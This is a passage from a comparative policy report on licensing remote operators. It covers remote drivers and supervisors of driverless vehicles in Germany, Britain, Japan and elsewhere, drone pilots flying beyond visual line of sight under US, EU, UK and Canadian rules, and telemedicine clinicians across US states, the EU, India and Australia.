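where *v* is the speed at which the delay crossed the limit and *t* is the new delay in seconds. At 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow from 50 to 40 km/h. At 0.3 seconds, the danger point cited in Senator Markey's report, the formula alone would give about 33 km/h.

The formula is easy to apply, but it does not hold the overall risk constant. Slowing down also shortens the braking distance, which reduces the risk. However, a longer delay may make steering harder in ways the extra metres do not reflect.

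The control station must display the current latency, the vehicle's projected path and its estimated stopping distance, including the distance covered during that delay. It must also alert the driver when the delay exceeds the limit. Sound from around the vehicle must arrive within the same delay limit as the picture, so that a siren roughly matches what the driver sees.

#### Who approves what

The owner needs two approvals. The KBA approves each vehicle together with its remote-driving equipment, and the state authority then approves the area where the vehicle may run. In the application for the second approval, the owner has to name its remote drivers and prove that it employs and has trained each of them. The state authority must be satisfied that there are enough remote drivers, and it can also require a safety driver on board for an initial period.

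As with technical supervisors, the state assesses named individuals but gives the permission to the owner. If the authority learns that the owner has used an unqualified driver, it must revoke the owner's area approval. This is harsher than California's rule, which requires the company to remove the person. Authorities can also ban a specific person from remote driving under Germany's general licensing rules, and the owner must then stop using that driver.

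A remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time. But *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, the law firm CMS's guide to the ordinance, argues that one person may monitor several automated vehicles as long as they actively drive only one. In its example, an automated delivery van cannot determine how to get around roadworks, so a remote driver steers it past them for a few seconds and then hands control back.

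Such a van could fall under both German regimes on the same trip, because the ordinance does not change the rules on driverless vehicles. Someone who both approves its manoeuvres and steers it would seem to need the credentials of both roles. A company might prefer to split the work between a technical supervisor's deputy and a remote driver, although each handover would take time and could cause misunderstandings.

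CMS also expects freight companies to benefit commercially. Limits on driving hours apply to the remote driver, not the lorry, so a fresh driver can take over at the control station and keep the lorry moving.

### Britain licenses the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers create a licensing scheme for companies that run "no-user-in-charge" journeys, in which no responsible person is in the vehicle. A licensed operator takes general responsibility for detecting problems during a journey and responding to them.

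To get a licence, a company must show that it has a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to carry out these duties. The Act does not create a driving test or personal licence for the people in the control room, so their qualifications will depend on the regulations and on what the regulator accepts as competent. The Act is based on a 2022 report by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which also recommended that operators have suitable premises (including an establishment in Great Britain), a suitable person to oversee operations, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an operation is safe enough.

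This approach avoids setting a qualification before anyone knows what the job requires, a mistake Germany arguably made with its engineering requirement. But as with employer certification, a careless supervisor could move to another operator.

The full scheme is not yet in place in December 2026, and the government's 2025 timetable puts it in the second half of 2027. The government planned to use a separate permit under the same Act for earlier pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services, starting in spring 2026. That permit also goes to the company, and the local licensing authority has to consent if the service resembles a taxi. Operator licensing in Britain is therefore still mostly a plan, with no record of refusals or withdrawals to judge it by.

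In Britain, the Act's operator licence is for vehicles that drive themselves, so it does not cover remote driving. The Law Commission of England and Wales published advice on remote driving in February 2023. It found that no law expressly requires a driver to be inside the vehicle, but that older rules about having proper control and a full view of the road make the legal position uncertain. It recommended a quick ban on remote driving from beyond line of sight with nobody in the vehicle, unless the company has persuaded the government that its system is safe. For the longer term, it recommended a full licensing system for remote-driving companies. The remote driver would still have a driver's responsibilities, but would not be held responsible for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

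The Commission also advised Britain to ban remote driving from abroad until it has suitable international agreements. British police cannot easily question, breathalyse or arrest a driver in another country, and a British court may struggle to enforce a driving ban there. Distance is a weaker reason for the ban, because a control station in northern France could be closer to a car in Kent than a station in Glasgow, and its connection might be faster.

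Germany's ordinance and California's new law also require remote drivers to be in the country. All three treat remote assistance less strictly or leave its location open, even though the argument about enforcement also applies to an assistant whose wrong answer causes a crash. The difference is easier to defend if the vehicle can reliably catch the assistant's mistakes, but in Austin it failed to do so.

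### Japan does not require a driving licence

Japan changed its Road Traffic Act in 2022 to allow driverless services, and the new rules took effect in April 2023. A company must submit an operating plan and get a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The commission consults the municipality where the service will run.

The company must designate a supervisor, who can be on board or at a remote monitoring site. A remote supervisor checks that the monitoring equipment is working and ends the automated trip if it isn't. After a crash, the supervisor must call the emergency services and send staff to the scene. The company must train both the supervisor and the staff who go out to the vehicle.

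The supervisor does not need a driving licence, because Japanese law does not count this kind of service as driving. But someone who steers a vehicle remotely in a trial counts as its driver and needs a licence. In May 2023, the first permit went to a service in Eiheiji, Fukui Prefecture, where small, slow vehicles follow a fixed route.

Japan's rule fits the supervisor's listed duties quite well, since phoning an ambulance or noticing that a video link has failed does not take driving skill. It would fit less well if supervisors also had to decide whether a vehicle may pass a stopped bus, because they would then need to know the traffic rules. A written test could check that knowledge without requiring a driving licence.

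Germany requires the person supervising a driverless minibus to be an engineer with a driving licence, while Japan accepts someone who is not an engineer and has no licence. There is no good comparison of the two countries' safety records, and one would be hard to make because there are so few services, mostly on simple routes.

### Switzerland, France and the UN

Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving came into force on 1 March 2025. Driverless vehicles may use officially approved routes, and operators in a control centre monitor the vehicles. Each vehicle must carry a recorder that logs emergency manoeuvres, collisions and safety-relevant faults while the automated system is on. This log should make it easier to tell a vehicle's failure from an operator's if investigators also have a record of what the operator saw and did.

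France allows automated passenger services on predefined routes or in predefined zones. The person who intervenes remotely must have an authorisation, or *habilitation*, which is closer to certification for a particular job than to a driving licence. DGITM distinguishes this person from the supervisor who checks procedures, which adds a second layer of human oversight inside the company. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles includes a similar role, the remote intervention operator, but expressly excludes driving from it. A French or German company that wants its staff to drive vehicles remotely must therefore rely on national law.

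In summer 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first internationally harmonised rules for autonomous vehicles, according to *UNECE verabschiedet Regelwerk für vollständig autonome Fahrzeuge* (2026). *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, an article in the trade magazine Autohaus, summarises the standard as being at least as safe as a human. The rules cover vehicle approval and do not create a licence for remote staff. A manufacturer that relies on remote help for safety would presumably have to explain how that help works, but each country still decides who may provide it.

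The UN's 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats that requirement as met when an automated system complies with the country's technical and operating rules. Germany can therefore comply with the convention without treating its technical supervisor as a driver.

The table compares the regimes that set the clearest conditions. The row on remote driving in Britain shows the Law Commission's proposal, which is not yet law.

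| Regime | Who holds the permission | What the person must prove | Where the person may sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driverless vehicles | Manufacturer for the vehicle, owner for the operating area | Engineering or technician's qualification, manufacturer's training, driving licence, reliability | Not stated in the Act or section 14; on the spot during tests |
| Germany, remote driving | Owner, for both the vehicle and the operating area | Age 21, three years with a European licence, employment by the owner, training, medical fitness | In Germany |
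| Britain, driverless vehicles | Operating company, once licensing begins | No personal licence under the Act; the operator must show competence | Left to regulations and licence conditions |
| Britain, remote driving (proposed) | Remote-driving company | Driving licence | Not abroad until international agreements exist |
| Japan, driverless services | Operating company | Company training; no driving licence | On board or at a remote monitoring site |

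## Drone pilots beyond visual line of sight

Aviation authorities have licensed pilots for about a century, and most began regulating drones the same way, by certifying the person at the controls. This works well for a surveyor who flies a drone over a roof and watches it throughout, but less well for a drone ten miles away on a route that software planned. Such flights are beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning the pilot cannot watch the aircraft with the naked eye. The European Union, Britain and Canada require more training and harder tests for BVLOS pilots. The United States has proposed dropping the pilot certificate for routine BVLOS flights and holding the operating company responsible, much as Britain and Japan do for driverless vehicles.

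### Traffic, lost links and automation

A pilot who can see the drone can also see the sky around it and steer it out of a helicopter's way. On a flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the pilot needs another way to detect the helicopter. This is easiest when the other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio, using ADS-B Out. Many gliders, balloons and older light aircraft do not broadcast their position, so the drone has to find them with radar, cameras or microphones, or people on the ground have to keep watch along the route.

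Remote pilots can have little time to avoid a collision. If a light aircraft at 100 knots and a drone at 20 metres per second fly straight at each other, they close a gap of one kilometre in about 14 seconds. In that time, an alert has to reach the pilot's screen, the pilot has to understand it and choose a manoeuvre, and the command has to travel back to the drone. It is usually safer for the drone to avoid the other aircraft automatically while the pilot supervises.

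The radio link can also fail. A driverless car that loses its connection can normally stop where it is, but a drone has to keep flying or come down. Engineers therefore program a response, such as circling while the drone tries to reconnect, flying home, or landing at a chosen site. None of these is safe everywhere, and the pilot cannot help until the link returns, so whoever wrote the procedure and picked the landing sites has already made the most important decisions.

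Both problems push companies towards automation, and the pilot's job starts to resemble that of a remote assistant or a monitor. Lawmakers disagree about whether such a person is still a pilot. The EU's basic aviation regulation counts someone as a remote pilot if they monitor an automated flight and can change its course at any time. Under the American proposal, the same person would be a "flight coordinator" and would not need a pilot certificate.

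### The American certificate and its waivers

Part 107 of the US federal aviation regulations dates from 2016 and covers drones of up to 55 pounds, as Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight* explains. Part 107 requires each flight to have a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it.

To get the certificate, an applicant must be at least 16, understand English, and score at least 70% on a test of 60 multiple-choice questions. The test covers subjects such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also vets applicants. Certified pilots take a free online refresher course every two years. There is no flying test, so someone can get the certificate without ever having flown a drone.

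The certificate generally covers only flights within the pilot's sight (Perkins Coie, *FAA Proposes New Rule To Normalize Beyond Visual Line Of Sight Operations*, 2025). To fly beyond that range, an operator needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The applicant has to show that the flights will be safe without the usual rule, for example by describing the route, the detection equipment and the crew's training. The waiver names a responsible person who answers to the FAA for compliance with the waiver's conditions. A pilot also needs a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time.

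*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, describes a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has allowed BVLOS flights but limited their growth.

The personal certificate probably adds less to the safety of these flights than its legal importance suggests. The exam was designed for flights within sight and tests no practical skill. Most of the checks specific to BVLOS flying come from the waiver, which approves an operation. The American system had therefore already moved partly towards approving organisations before the FAA proposed to complete that move.

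### Europe's three categories

The EU sorts drone flights by risk. The **open category** covers drones under 25 kg that stay within sight and below 120 metres, and operators need no authorisation in advance. For most of these flights, the pilot takes an online course and a 40-question multiple-choice exam, also online, with a pass mark of 75%. Pilots who want to fly somewhat heavier drones near people must also practise on their own, declare that they have done so, and pass a further 30-question exam.

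Most BVLOS flights fall into the "specific" category. For some common types of flight, the operator only has to declare that it will follow a standard scenario. The standard BVLOS scenario lets a drone fly up to one kilometre from the pilot, or two if observers watch the airspace, over controlled ground in a sparsely populated area. The pilot needs a certificate of theoretical knowledge and proof of completed practical training. For flights that go beyond a standard scenario, the operator submits a risk assessment to the national aviation authority, which specifies the competence pilots need in the resulting authorisation.

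The **certified category** is for the riskiest flights, such as those that carry people. The authority certifies both the drone and the operator, and the pilot may need a licence.

In the specific category, the company gets permission for the operation, and the pilot must prove individual competence. A company with a good enough safety management system can obtain a certificate that lets it approve some of its own operations, but it cannot exempt its pilots from the competence requirements.

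### Britain, Canada and the international licence

Britain kept the EU's categories after leaving the EU, but has since developed its own qualifications. In 2025 the Civil Aviation Authority introduced remote pilot certificates. The first level covers flights within sight, and higher levels extend to BVLOS flights in more demanding conditions. Candidates take a theory exam and a practical flight assessment with an organisation the authority has approved. The company also needs authorisation for the operation.

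Britain grades its drone pilot certificates, so a company hiring there for BVLOS work can ask for the right level. An American employer cannot tell from the certificate whether an applicant has supervised a thousand long flights or passed the test last week.

Canada's new rules took effect in November 2025 and created a pilot certificate for "Level 1 Complex Operations", which allows lower-risk BVLOS flights away from populated areas, or over sparsely populated ones, without a special permit for each operation. Candidates must be at least 18, complete at least 20 hours of ground school, and pass both an exam and a flight review, in which a qualified reviewer watches them plan and fly. Furchtgott-Roth cites the Canadian rules, alongside BVLOS rules in Kenya and Nigeria, in a commentary on the American proposal for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

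The pilot must also work under an operator certificate, which makes the organisation responsible for its procedures, maintenance and training. Canada therefore has someone outside the company check the pilot, and also holds the company to account. Doing both costs more than doing either alone, but it covers both incompetent pilots and companies that give competent pilots badly planned routes.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has created a remote pilot licence for international flights, mainly by large drones that share airspace with airliners. Applicants must be at least 18, show knowledge and skill in the relevant category of aircraft, and pass the same type of medical examination as air traffic controllers. This requirement is sensible because both jobs involve watching screens and managing aircraft from the ground. ICAO originally set the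 licensing standards to apply from 3 November 2022. Its companion standards for companies that operate such drones internationally apply from 26 November 2026. ICAO does not issue licences itself, and it leaves national authorities to decide what a pilot needs for a small drone that stays within one country.

### The American proposal to license the company

The FAA published its proposal for routine BVLOS flights in the Federal Register on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025). The proposal would add Part 108 to the US aviation regulations, mainly for flights below 400 feet. The final version is not yet public, so the details below could change.

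A company would need one of two approvals. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a permit would cover lower-risk operations with limits on fleet size and weight, and the FAA could issue it quickly. A certificate would cover larger or riskier operations and require a more thorough review. Certificate holders would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and correcting hazards.

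Permits would still allow quite large operations. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the proposal, a package delivery permit would allow up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each. The drones could not carry hazardous materials and could fly only over areas in the three lowest of five population-density categories.

#### Supervisors and coordinators

The company would have to appoint an operations supervisor, who would have final authority over its drone operations and be responsible for their safety and security. Part 107 gives final authority over a flight to its pilot, so the proposal would move that authority to the company's management. The supervisor would have to know the regulations, the company's policies and the requirements for each aircraft, and ensure that everyone else was properly trained.

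Flight coordinators would oversee the drones in flight and intervene if necessary. Neither they nor the supervisor would need an FAA pilot certificate. The company would decide who was qualified and authorise them to direct flights. A person running a drone business alone could fill every role, and Nilsson notes that sole operators would be exempt from several safety-management requirements.

Everyone involved in operations would need training on the regulations and the aircraft's limitations. Some kinds of work would require extra subjects. Crop-spraying staff, for example, would have to learn how to handle chemicals safely and where to find the nearest poison control centre. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, reports that coordinators would also need five hours of experience on each type of drone they supervise.

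The proposal would require only five hours of practical experience, but Part 107 requires none. It would in effect replace an independent exam that involves no flying with experience that the employer checks. For supervising an automated fleet, experience on the actual system may well be more useful than the exam. Requiring both would be better, since a short exam on airspace and weather costs little and the FAA already runs one.

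#### Security checks and the number of drones

The TSA could require supervisors, coordinators and some other staff to pass a security assessment, which at the highest level includes a terrorist watchlist check, an immigration check and a fingerprint-based criminal records check. The government would use the assessment to screen out people who might deliberately misuse a drone. It would leave it to employers to check competence, so a coordinator might never take a federal exam.

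Under the proposal, a company must not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. There is no fixed limit, and the FAA would consider plans to fly several drones case by case. Emergencies matter here because a coordinator who can easily watch a dozen drones on a calm afternoon might be overwhelmed when a storm affects all of them at once. California took a similar approach to robotaxis when it replaced a fixed ratio with a duty to have enough staff. The drone rule's effect will depend largely on what evidence the FAA demands before it accepts a company's number.

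### One delivery under both sets of rules

Suppose a hospital wants to use a drone to carry its own insulin to its own clinic, eight miles away across farmland. On the way, the drone will meet a crop-spraying plane that does not broadcast its position.

The hospital's ownership of both the insulin and the clinic matters because the FAA cannot waive the line-of-sight rule for flights that carry other people's property for payment. Commercial delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline have therefore had to obtain air carrier certificates under a different part of the regulations. The table assumes the hospital would use a package delivery permit under Part 108.

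| Step | Part 107 with a waiver | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to fly | The hospital applies for a waiver, which names a responsible person | The hospital gets a permit and the FAA's approval for the area |
| Condition of the drone | The remote pilot checks it before the flight | The manufacturer shows that the design meets accepted standards; the hospital maintains the drone |
| Competence of the person at the screen | The FAA tests the pilot's knowledge; the hospital provides any training the waiver requires | The operations supervisor ensures that the coordinator has been trained; the TSA may run a security check |
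| Decision to launch | The remote pilot | The coordinator, under the operations supervisor's final authority |
| Avoiding the crop-spraying plane | The remote pilot must give way, using the method in the waiver | The plane's pilot must generally give way |
| Loss of the radio link | The remote pilot, following the procedure in the waiver | The hospital is responsible for the procedure and must report the loss; the coordinator monitors what it can |
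| Enforcement after a violation | The FAA can suspend the pilot's certificate or cancel the waiver | The FAA can act against the hospital's permit |

The hospital might also hire an automated data service provider, a company that tracks air traffic and helps keep drones apart. The FAA would approve and regulate these providers under another new set of rules, Part 146. If the provider's system failed and two drones collided, investigators would have to examine the provider, the hospital and the manufacturer, as well as the coordinator.

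Responsibility for each task is clearer under Part 107 because one named pilot bears most of it. This can be unfair to a pilot who had no say in the route, the choice of drone or the number of people on shift, and who could still lose a certificate over a flight that the hospital planned badly. Under Part 108, the regulator would look first at the organisation that made those choices.

The proposal would do less about the coordinator who really was careless. Coordinators would not need a pilot certificate, so the FAA would have none to suspend, and the hospital could dismiss the coordinator without any other drone company finding out. The FAA could at least identify the person, because the hospital would have to record which staff it assigned to each flight. A register of coordinators would let the FAA bar someone who had repeatedly ignored alerts, even if coordinators took no exam.

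### The case for the company model

The strongest argument for Part 108 is that companies already control most of what makes an automated flight safe. They choose the routes, the landing sites and the software, and a mistake in any of these can affect the whole fleet. If a company has programmed a hundred drones badly, the FAA could ground them all by acting against its permit, rather than against one pilot at a time.

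The present system also takes a lot of work because each waiver requires the FAA to assess an individual operation, even if it closely resembles others the agency has approved. NBAA (2025), which represents more than 11,000 companies that use business aircraft, calls the proposed rule foundational to bringing drones into shared airspace. This supports having a rule but is weak evidence that supervisors should not need certificates.

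Another advantage is that companies would have to report each drone's total flight hours to the FAA, along with unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and any flight that caused more than $500 of property damage. The FAA could then calculate each company's rate of incidents per flight hour. Outsiders cannot calculate such a rate for robotaxi companies' remote assistants. The FAA would probably learn less about the coordinators themselves, since its list of reportable events does not include interventions that prevented an incident.

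### What pilots and operators objected to

Many operators objected that coordinators would give only high-level commands, such as an instruction to land, and could not fly a drone manually. According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that reviewed the public comments, commenters also feared losing human intervention as a backstop and expected the rule to ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots.

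The second complaint is more persuasive. A pilot who steers a drone along a damaged power line makes constant small judgements, and forcing the pilot's company to buy an automated system could add cost without making the flight safer. Manual control is still a poor backup when the link fails or the video lags, and someone who supervises automated flights all week may be out of practice at flying. The rule could allow for both kinds of flight by keeping certified pilots for manual BVLOS flights and using coordinators for automated ones.

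For simple, low-risk flights, DroneXL proposed keeping the remote pilot in command as the only required role and requiring ten hours of experience on each type of drone. The pilot could gain all ten hours while keeping the drone in sight. A small survey firm could comply without appointing a supervisor. The plan would be less useful for a delivery company with a hundred drones, where the main risks come from software and staffing that no single pilot controls.

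Operators also worried about losing their waivers. DLA Piper reports that the proposal would end new BVLOS waivers under Part 107, and that industry associations wanted a simple way for operators with good safety records to move to the new system. Flights within sight would stay under Part 107 and still require a certified pilot. A photographer flying a two-pound drone over a garden would therefore have to pass an exam that a delivery fleet's coordinator would not. The photographer may be flying by hand, which justifies some difference, but it is hard to see why the coordinator should not also have to understand an airspace map.

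TTD, a federation of 39 transport unions, warned of new safety challenges for commercial planes and emergency aircraft, and endorsed the Air Line Pilots Association's comments.

### Who has to give way

The most contentious part of the proposal concerned the pilots of other aircraft. At present, a drone under Part 107 must give way to all of them. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the public comments, explains that a Part 108 drone would instead have priority over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft was:

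- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
- in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Class B or C)
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over an area in the highest population-density category

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed this change. AOPA (2025), which represents 300,000 American pilots and aircraft owners, was among the critics. It wanted to keep the principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way, and to require BVLOS drones to detect every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. It also issued a joint statement of safety concerns with nine other groups, including those representing balloonists, parachutists and agricultural pilots.

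The pilots have a good point. A drone can be hard to spot from a cockpit even for a pilot who is looking for it, and a balloon can hardly turn out of its way. The change would also shift part of the duty to avoid a crash from the drone's pilot to other pilots, who never chose to share the sky with it. If the hospital's drone hit the crop-spraying plane, the hospital could argue that the plane's pilot had broken the right-of-way rule, and a court might treat the violation as evidence of negligence.

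Detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position is expensive for the drone industry, and some commenters doubted that the technology was proven. Many commenters preferred wider use of position broadcasting, particularly with cheap portable devices. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but did not propose it because of the cost to their owners. A portable device looks like the best compromise if it is cheap and can warn the pilot when it stops working. Whoever pays for it, the drone would then have a signal to detect, and the rule would no longer depend on a pilot seeing a small drone in time.

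### The final rule in December 2026

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and another 16 months to issue the final rule. The agency published the proposal almost 11 months late. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period for 14 days, but only on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible. None of its seven questions concerned the qualifications of supervisors or coordinators, so there is little sign that the agency was reconsidering that part of the proposal.

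On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent the final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the text was not yet public. The review was still under way on 3 December, when Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA had until 7 December to publish the rule. Ryan also reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions.

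The FAA missed Congress's deadline for the Part 108 rule. The rule was still under review on the morning of 8 December, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Until a final rule takes effect, an American company that wants to fly small drones out of sight under Part 107 needs both a waiver and a certified remote pilot.

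## Clinicians who treat patients at a distance

A doctor needs a personal licence, whether they work for a hospital or a website, and a medical board can revoke it. A licence covers only a certain territory, so lawmakers have to decide where treatment happens when doctor and patient are in different places. That decision determines which jurisdiction's licence the doctor needs and who hears a complaint.

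American states generally hold that treatment happens where the patient is at the time of the consultation, while EU law looks to where the provider is established. Under the American rule, a patient who calls their usual doctor from a hotel in another state may make the doctor's advice unlawful without either of them realising. *Prevalence of interstate telehealth comparing internet protocol and home address* notes that earlier studies put interstate visits at about 5% of all telehealth, but probably missed many travelling patients because they relied on home addresses.

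### A prescription from Colorado

The California Court of Appeal's *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007) shows how far the American rule reaches. In June 2005, John McKay, a 19-year-old student in California, ordered the antidepressant fluoxetine from a website based outside the United States. He reported moderate depression on a questionnaire and said he was not suicidal. A company in Florida forwarded the questionnaire to Christian Hageseth, a doctor in Colorado, who issued a prescription without speaking to him. A pharmacy in Mississippi mailed the pills. Several weeks later, McKay died by suicide.

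California charged Hageseth with the felony of practising medicine there without a licence. He argued that he had done nothing in California, since his part ended when he wrote the prescription in Colorado. The court held that the state could prosecute him as if he had been present, because he knew that McKay lived in California and that the pills would go there. His use of the internet and of companies in other states made no difference.

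Prosecutors did not need to show that the prescription contributed to McKay's death, because causing an injury is not part of the offence. By contrast, a missing licence often proves little in a negligence claim. Hageseth pleaded no contest in 2009 and faced up to a year in jail, according to Palo Alto Online's *Doctor convicted in Internet prescriptions case* (2009).

Hageseth did not rely on the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with one another, so the court did not rule on that argument. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, thought he should have raised it.

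Enforcement is a bigger practical weakness. The judges accepted that prescribing websites often hide their doctors' names and locations. A state may also need help from the doctor's home state, which can refuse if the two states disagree about which treatments should be legal. In January 2025, a Louisiana grand jury indicted a New York doctor accused of prescribing abortion pills to a patient in Louisiana, and New York's governor refused to extradite the doctor.

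California lets a doctor elsewhere advise a Californian colleague without a Californian licence, but the outside doctor must not give orders, take calls from patients in the state or have ultimate authority over their care. This resembles the distinction between a remote assistant and a remote driver. The distinction is easier to defend in medicine, because the person who receives the advice is a licensed doctor who can question it and is responsible for the decision.

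### The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact

A doctor who wants to treat patients in ten states may need ten licences. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, an agreement between states, speeds up the applications but does not create a national licence. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission's *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure* (2026) describes the process, which has four main steps:

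1. The doctor chooses a home state for the application. They must already hold a full licence there and have a link to the state: their main residence, at least a quarter of their practice, their employer or their federal tax residence.
2. The doctor pays $700 and applies for a "letter of qualification". The home state's board checks the application against common standards. These include accredited training, specialist certification, no more than three attempts at any stage of the licensing exam, and a clean criminal and disciplinary record.
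3. If the doctor qualifies, the board issues the letter, after 38 days on average.
4. The doctor selects other member states and pays each one's licence fee. Each state then issues its own full licence. This takes another 22 days on average.

By August 2026, the compact had 46 members: 44 states, the District of Columbia and Guam. Four had not yet started taking part, and two used it only to license doctors from elsewhere. The Medical Board of California (2026) was still asking the commission about fees that month. The commission replied that a doctor who came through the compact would hold the same Californian licence as any other doctor.

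The compact process is fast for medical licensing. In *Accelerating Access* (Freer, 2022), the chief medical executive of a Texas cancer centre recalls that getting a licence the ordinary way could take up to ten months. The North Carolina Medical Board's *A faster path to NC licensure* (2026) reports an average of nine days for compact applicants, not counting the wait for the letter. Doctors still have to renew each licence and meet each state's rules on continuing education.

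Under the compact, discipline in one member state also affects a doctor's licences in the others. If the home state revokes or suspends a doctor's licence, the licences obtained through the compact automatically get the same status. If another member state does so, the doctor's remaining licences are suspended for 90 days while the boards that issued them decide how to respond. Nothing comparable exists for remote assistants of driverless cars.

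By the end of July 2026, boards had disciplined 175 of the 65,558 doctors who had used the compact, or about 0.3%. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the compact makes care safer, because the compact excludes doctors with a disciplinary history.

### Registration instead of a licence

Some states have a lighter option for doctors who treat their residents only remotely. *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits Among Medicare Beneficiaries During the COVID-19 Pandemic* names Florida and Arizona as states that have permanently made this easier. In Florida, a doctor with a clean licence from another state can register as a telehealth provider. The doctor must carry liability insurance and name an agent in Florida to receive legal papers, and may not see patients in person there. The state can discipline anyone on the register.

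Arizona has a similar register and exempts some care from it, such as follow-up after an operation in another state. Vermont offers a short-term registration and a longer telehealth licence, and caps the number of patients under each. Alabama, Texas and Tennessee already had special licences for practising across state lines when the court decided Hageseth's case.

Registration seems a good compromise. A qualified doctor doesn't have to prove the same training again, and the patient's state gets the doctor's address, the name of the doctor's insurer and the power to act against the doctor. A state could register remote assistants in Michigan or the Philippines in the same way, without requiring them to move to the state or pass its driving test.

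### Europe looks to the provider

Article 3(d) of the EU's Directive 2011/24 on patients' rights treats telemedicine as taking place in the country where the provider is established. Article 4 applies that country's law and its standards of quality and safety. For example, a German clinic that treats a patient in Austria by video follows German rules.

It was unclear how this worked for treatment that is only partly remote. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asunto C-115/24* (2025), which concerned transparent braces sold under the name DrSmile. An Austrian dentist took each patient's medical history, scanned their jaw and did any preparatory work, then sent the images and a recommendation to a German clinic. The clinic had the only treatment contract with the patient. It supplied the braces and monitored progress through photographs patients sent by app.

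The Austrian Dental Chamber wanted to stop the dentist from taking part because the clinic had no Austrian authorisation. Austria's supreme court asked the EU court which country's rules applied.

The court held that telemedicine covers only care given entirely at a distance through information and communication technology. It assessed each service separately, even though all were part of the same treatment plan, and did not ask whether the treatment as a whole was mostly remote. German law therefore governs the clinic's remote monitoring, and Austrian law governs the scan and the other work done at the dentist's office.

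The court also rejected two grounds for applying Austrian professional rules to the clinic. EU law applies a host country's rules to professionals who travel there temporarily, but the clinic's staff had not travelled. The clinic's contract with the Austrian dentist also did not mean that the clinic itself was treating patients in Austria. The dentist provided the in-person care and answered for it under Austrian law.

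Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect the ruling to let companies offer care across borders with fewer regulatory hurdles. The ruling also gives each practitioner a clear set of rules. It serves patients less well, because if the braces damage a tooth, it may be hard to tell whether the scan or the monitoring was at fault, and complaints about the scan go to Austria while complaints about the monitoring go to Germany. A company could also base itself in whichever country supervises remote care least strictly.

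Some boundaries are still in dispute. The Ärztekammer für Wien (2025), Vienna's medical chamber, pointed out after the ruling that the Austrian court still had to decide the case. Taylor Wessing's *Request for a preliminary ruling by Federal Court of Justice* (2026) describes a German dispute over a ban on advertising remote treatment. The website in that case offered diagnoses and prescriptions to patients who submitted their symptoms online, much as McKay did in 2005.

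The EU's approach depends on member states trusting each other's training, for which EU law sets minimum requirements. American doctors have even more in common, since nearly all take one of two national licensing exams. Differences in competence therefore don't easily explain the stricter American rule, which has more to do with each state's wish to keep control over medicine within its borders.

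### Consultation rules in India and Australia

Guidelines in India and Australia try to define when a video call is good enough, which a doctor's licence does not specify. India's government issued its Telemedicine Practice Guidelines in March 2020, as the pandemic began. The Medical Board of Australia's telehealth guidelines have been in force in their current form since September 2023.

India lets a registered doctor treat patients remotely anywhere in the country, so doctors there don't face the licensing barriers between states that American doctors do. Australia, like the American states, bases its requirement on where the patient is. Hall & Wilcox's *Cross-border healthcare provided via telemedicine* explains that a doctor who treats patients in Australia needs Australian registration, wherever the doctor is.

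**Identity.** Indian doctors must give their name and qualifications, put their registration number on prescriptions, and confirm who the patient is. Anonymous consultations are not allowed, and doctors must check a patient's age if in any doubt. Australian guidelines also expect doctors to identify themselves and confirm the patient's identity.

In India, a patient who starts a remote consultation has implicitly consented to it. If a health worker or carer starts it, the doctor must get and record the patient's explicit consent. In Australia, the doctor must make sure the patient has given informed consent, including to any fees.

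India sorts medicines into lists that determine how doctors can prescribe them remotely. Doctors can prescribe over-the-counter medicines after any kind of consultation. Medicines on a second list require video if it is the first consultation, and those on a third are only for follow-up patients. Doctors cannot remotely prescribe narcotics and certain other tightly controlled drugs. Australia's medical board relies more on the doctor's judgement, but it does not support prescribing based on a questionnaire to a patient the doctor has never spoken to. A doctor who does so must be able to explain why it was appropriate.

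**Refusing remote care.** Under both sets of guidelines, the doctor should decide whether a remote consultation is adequate and send the patient for an in-person examination if it isn't. In an emergency, Indian doctors should normally provide only first aid, advice and an urgent referral.

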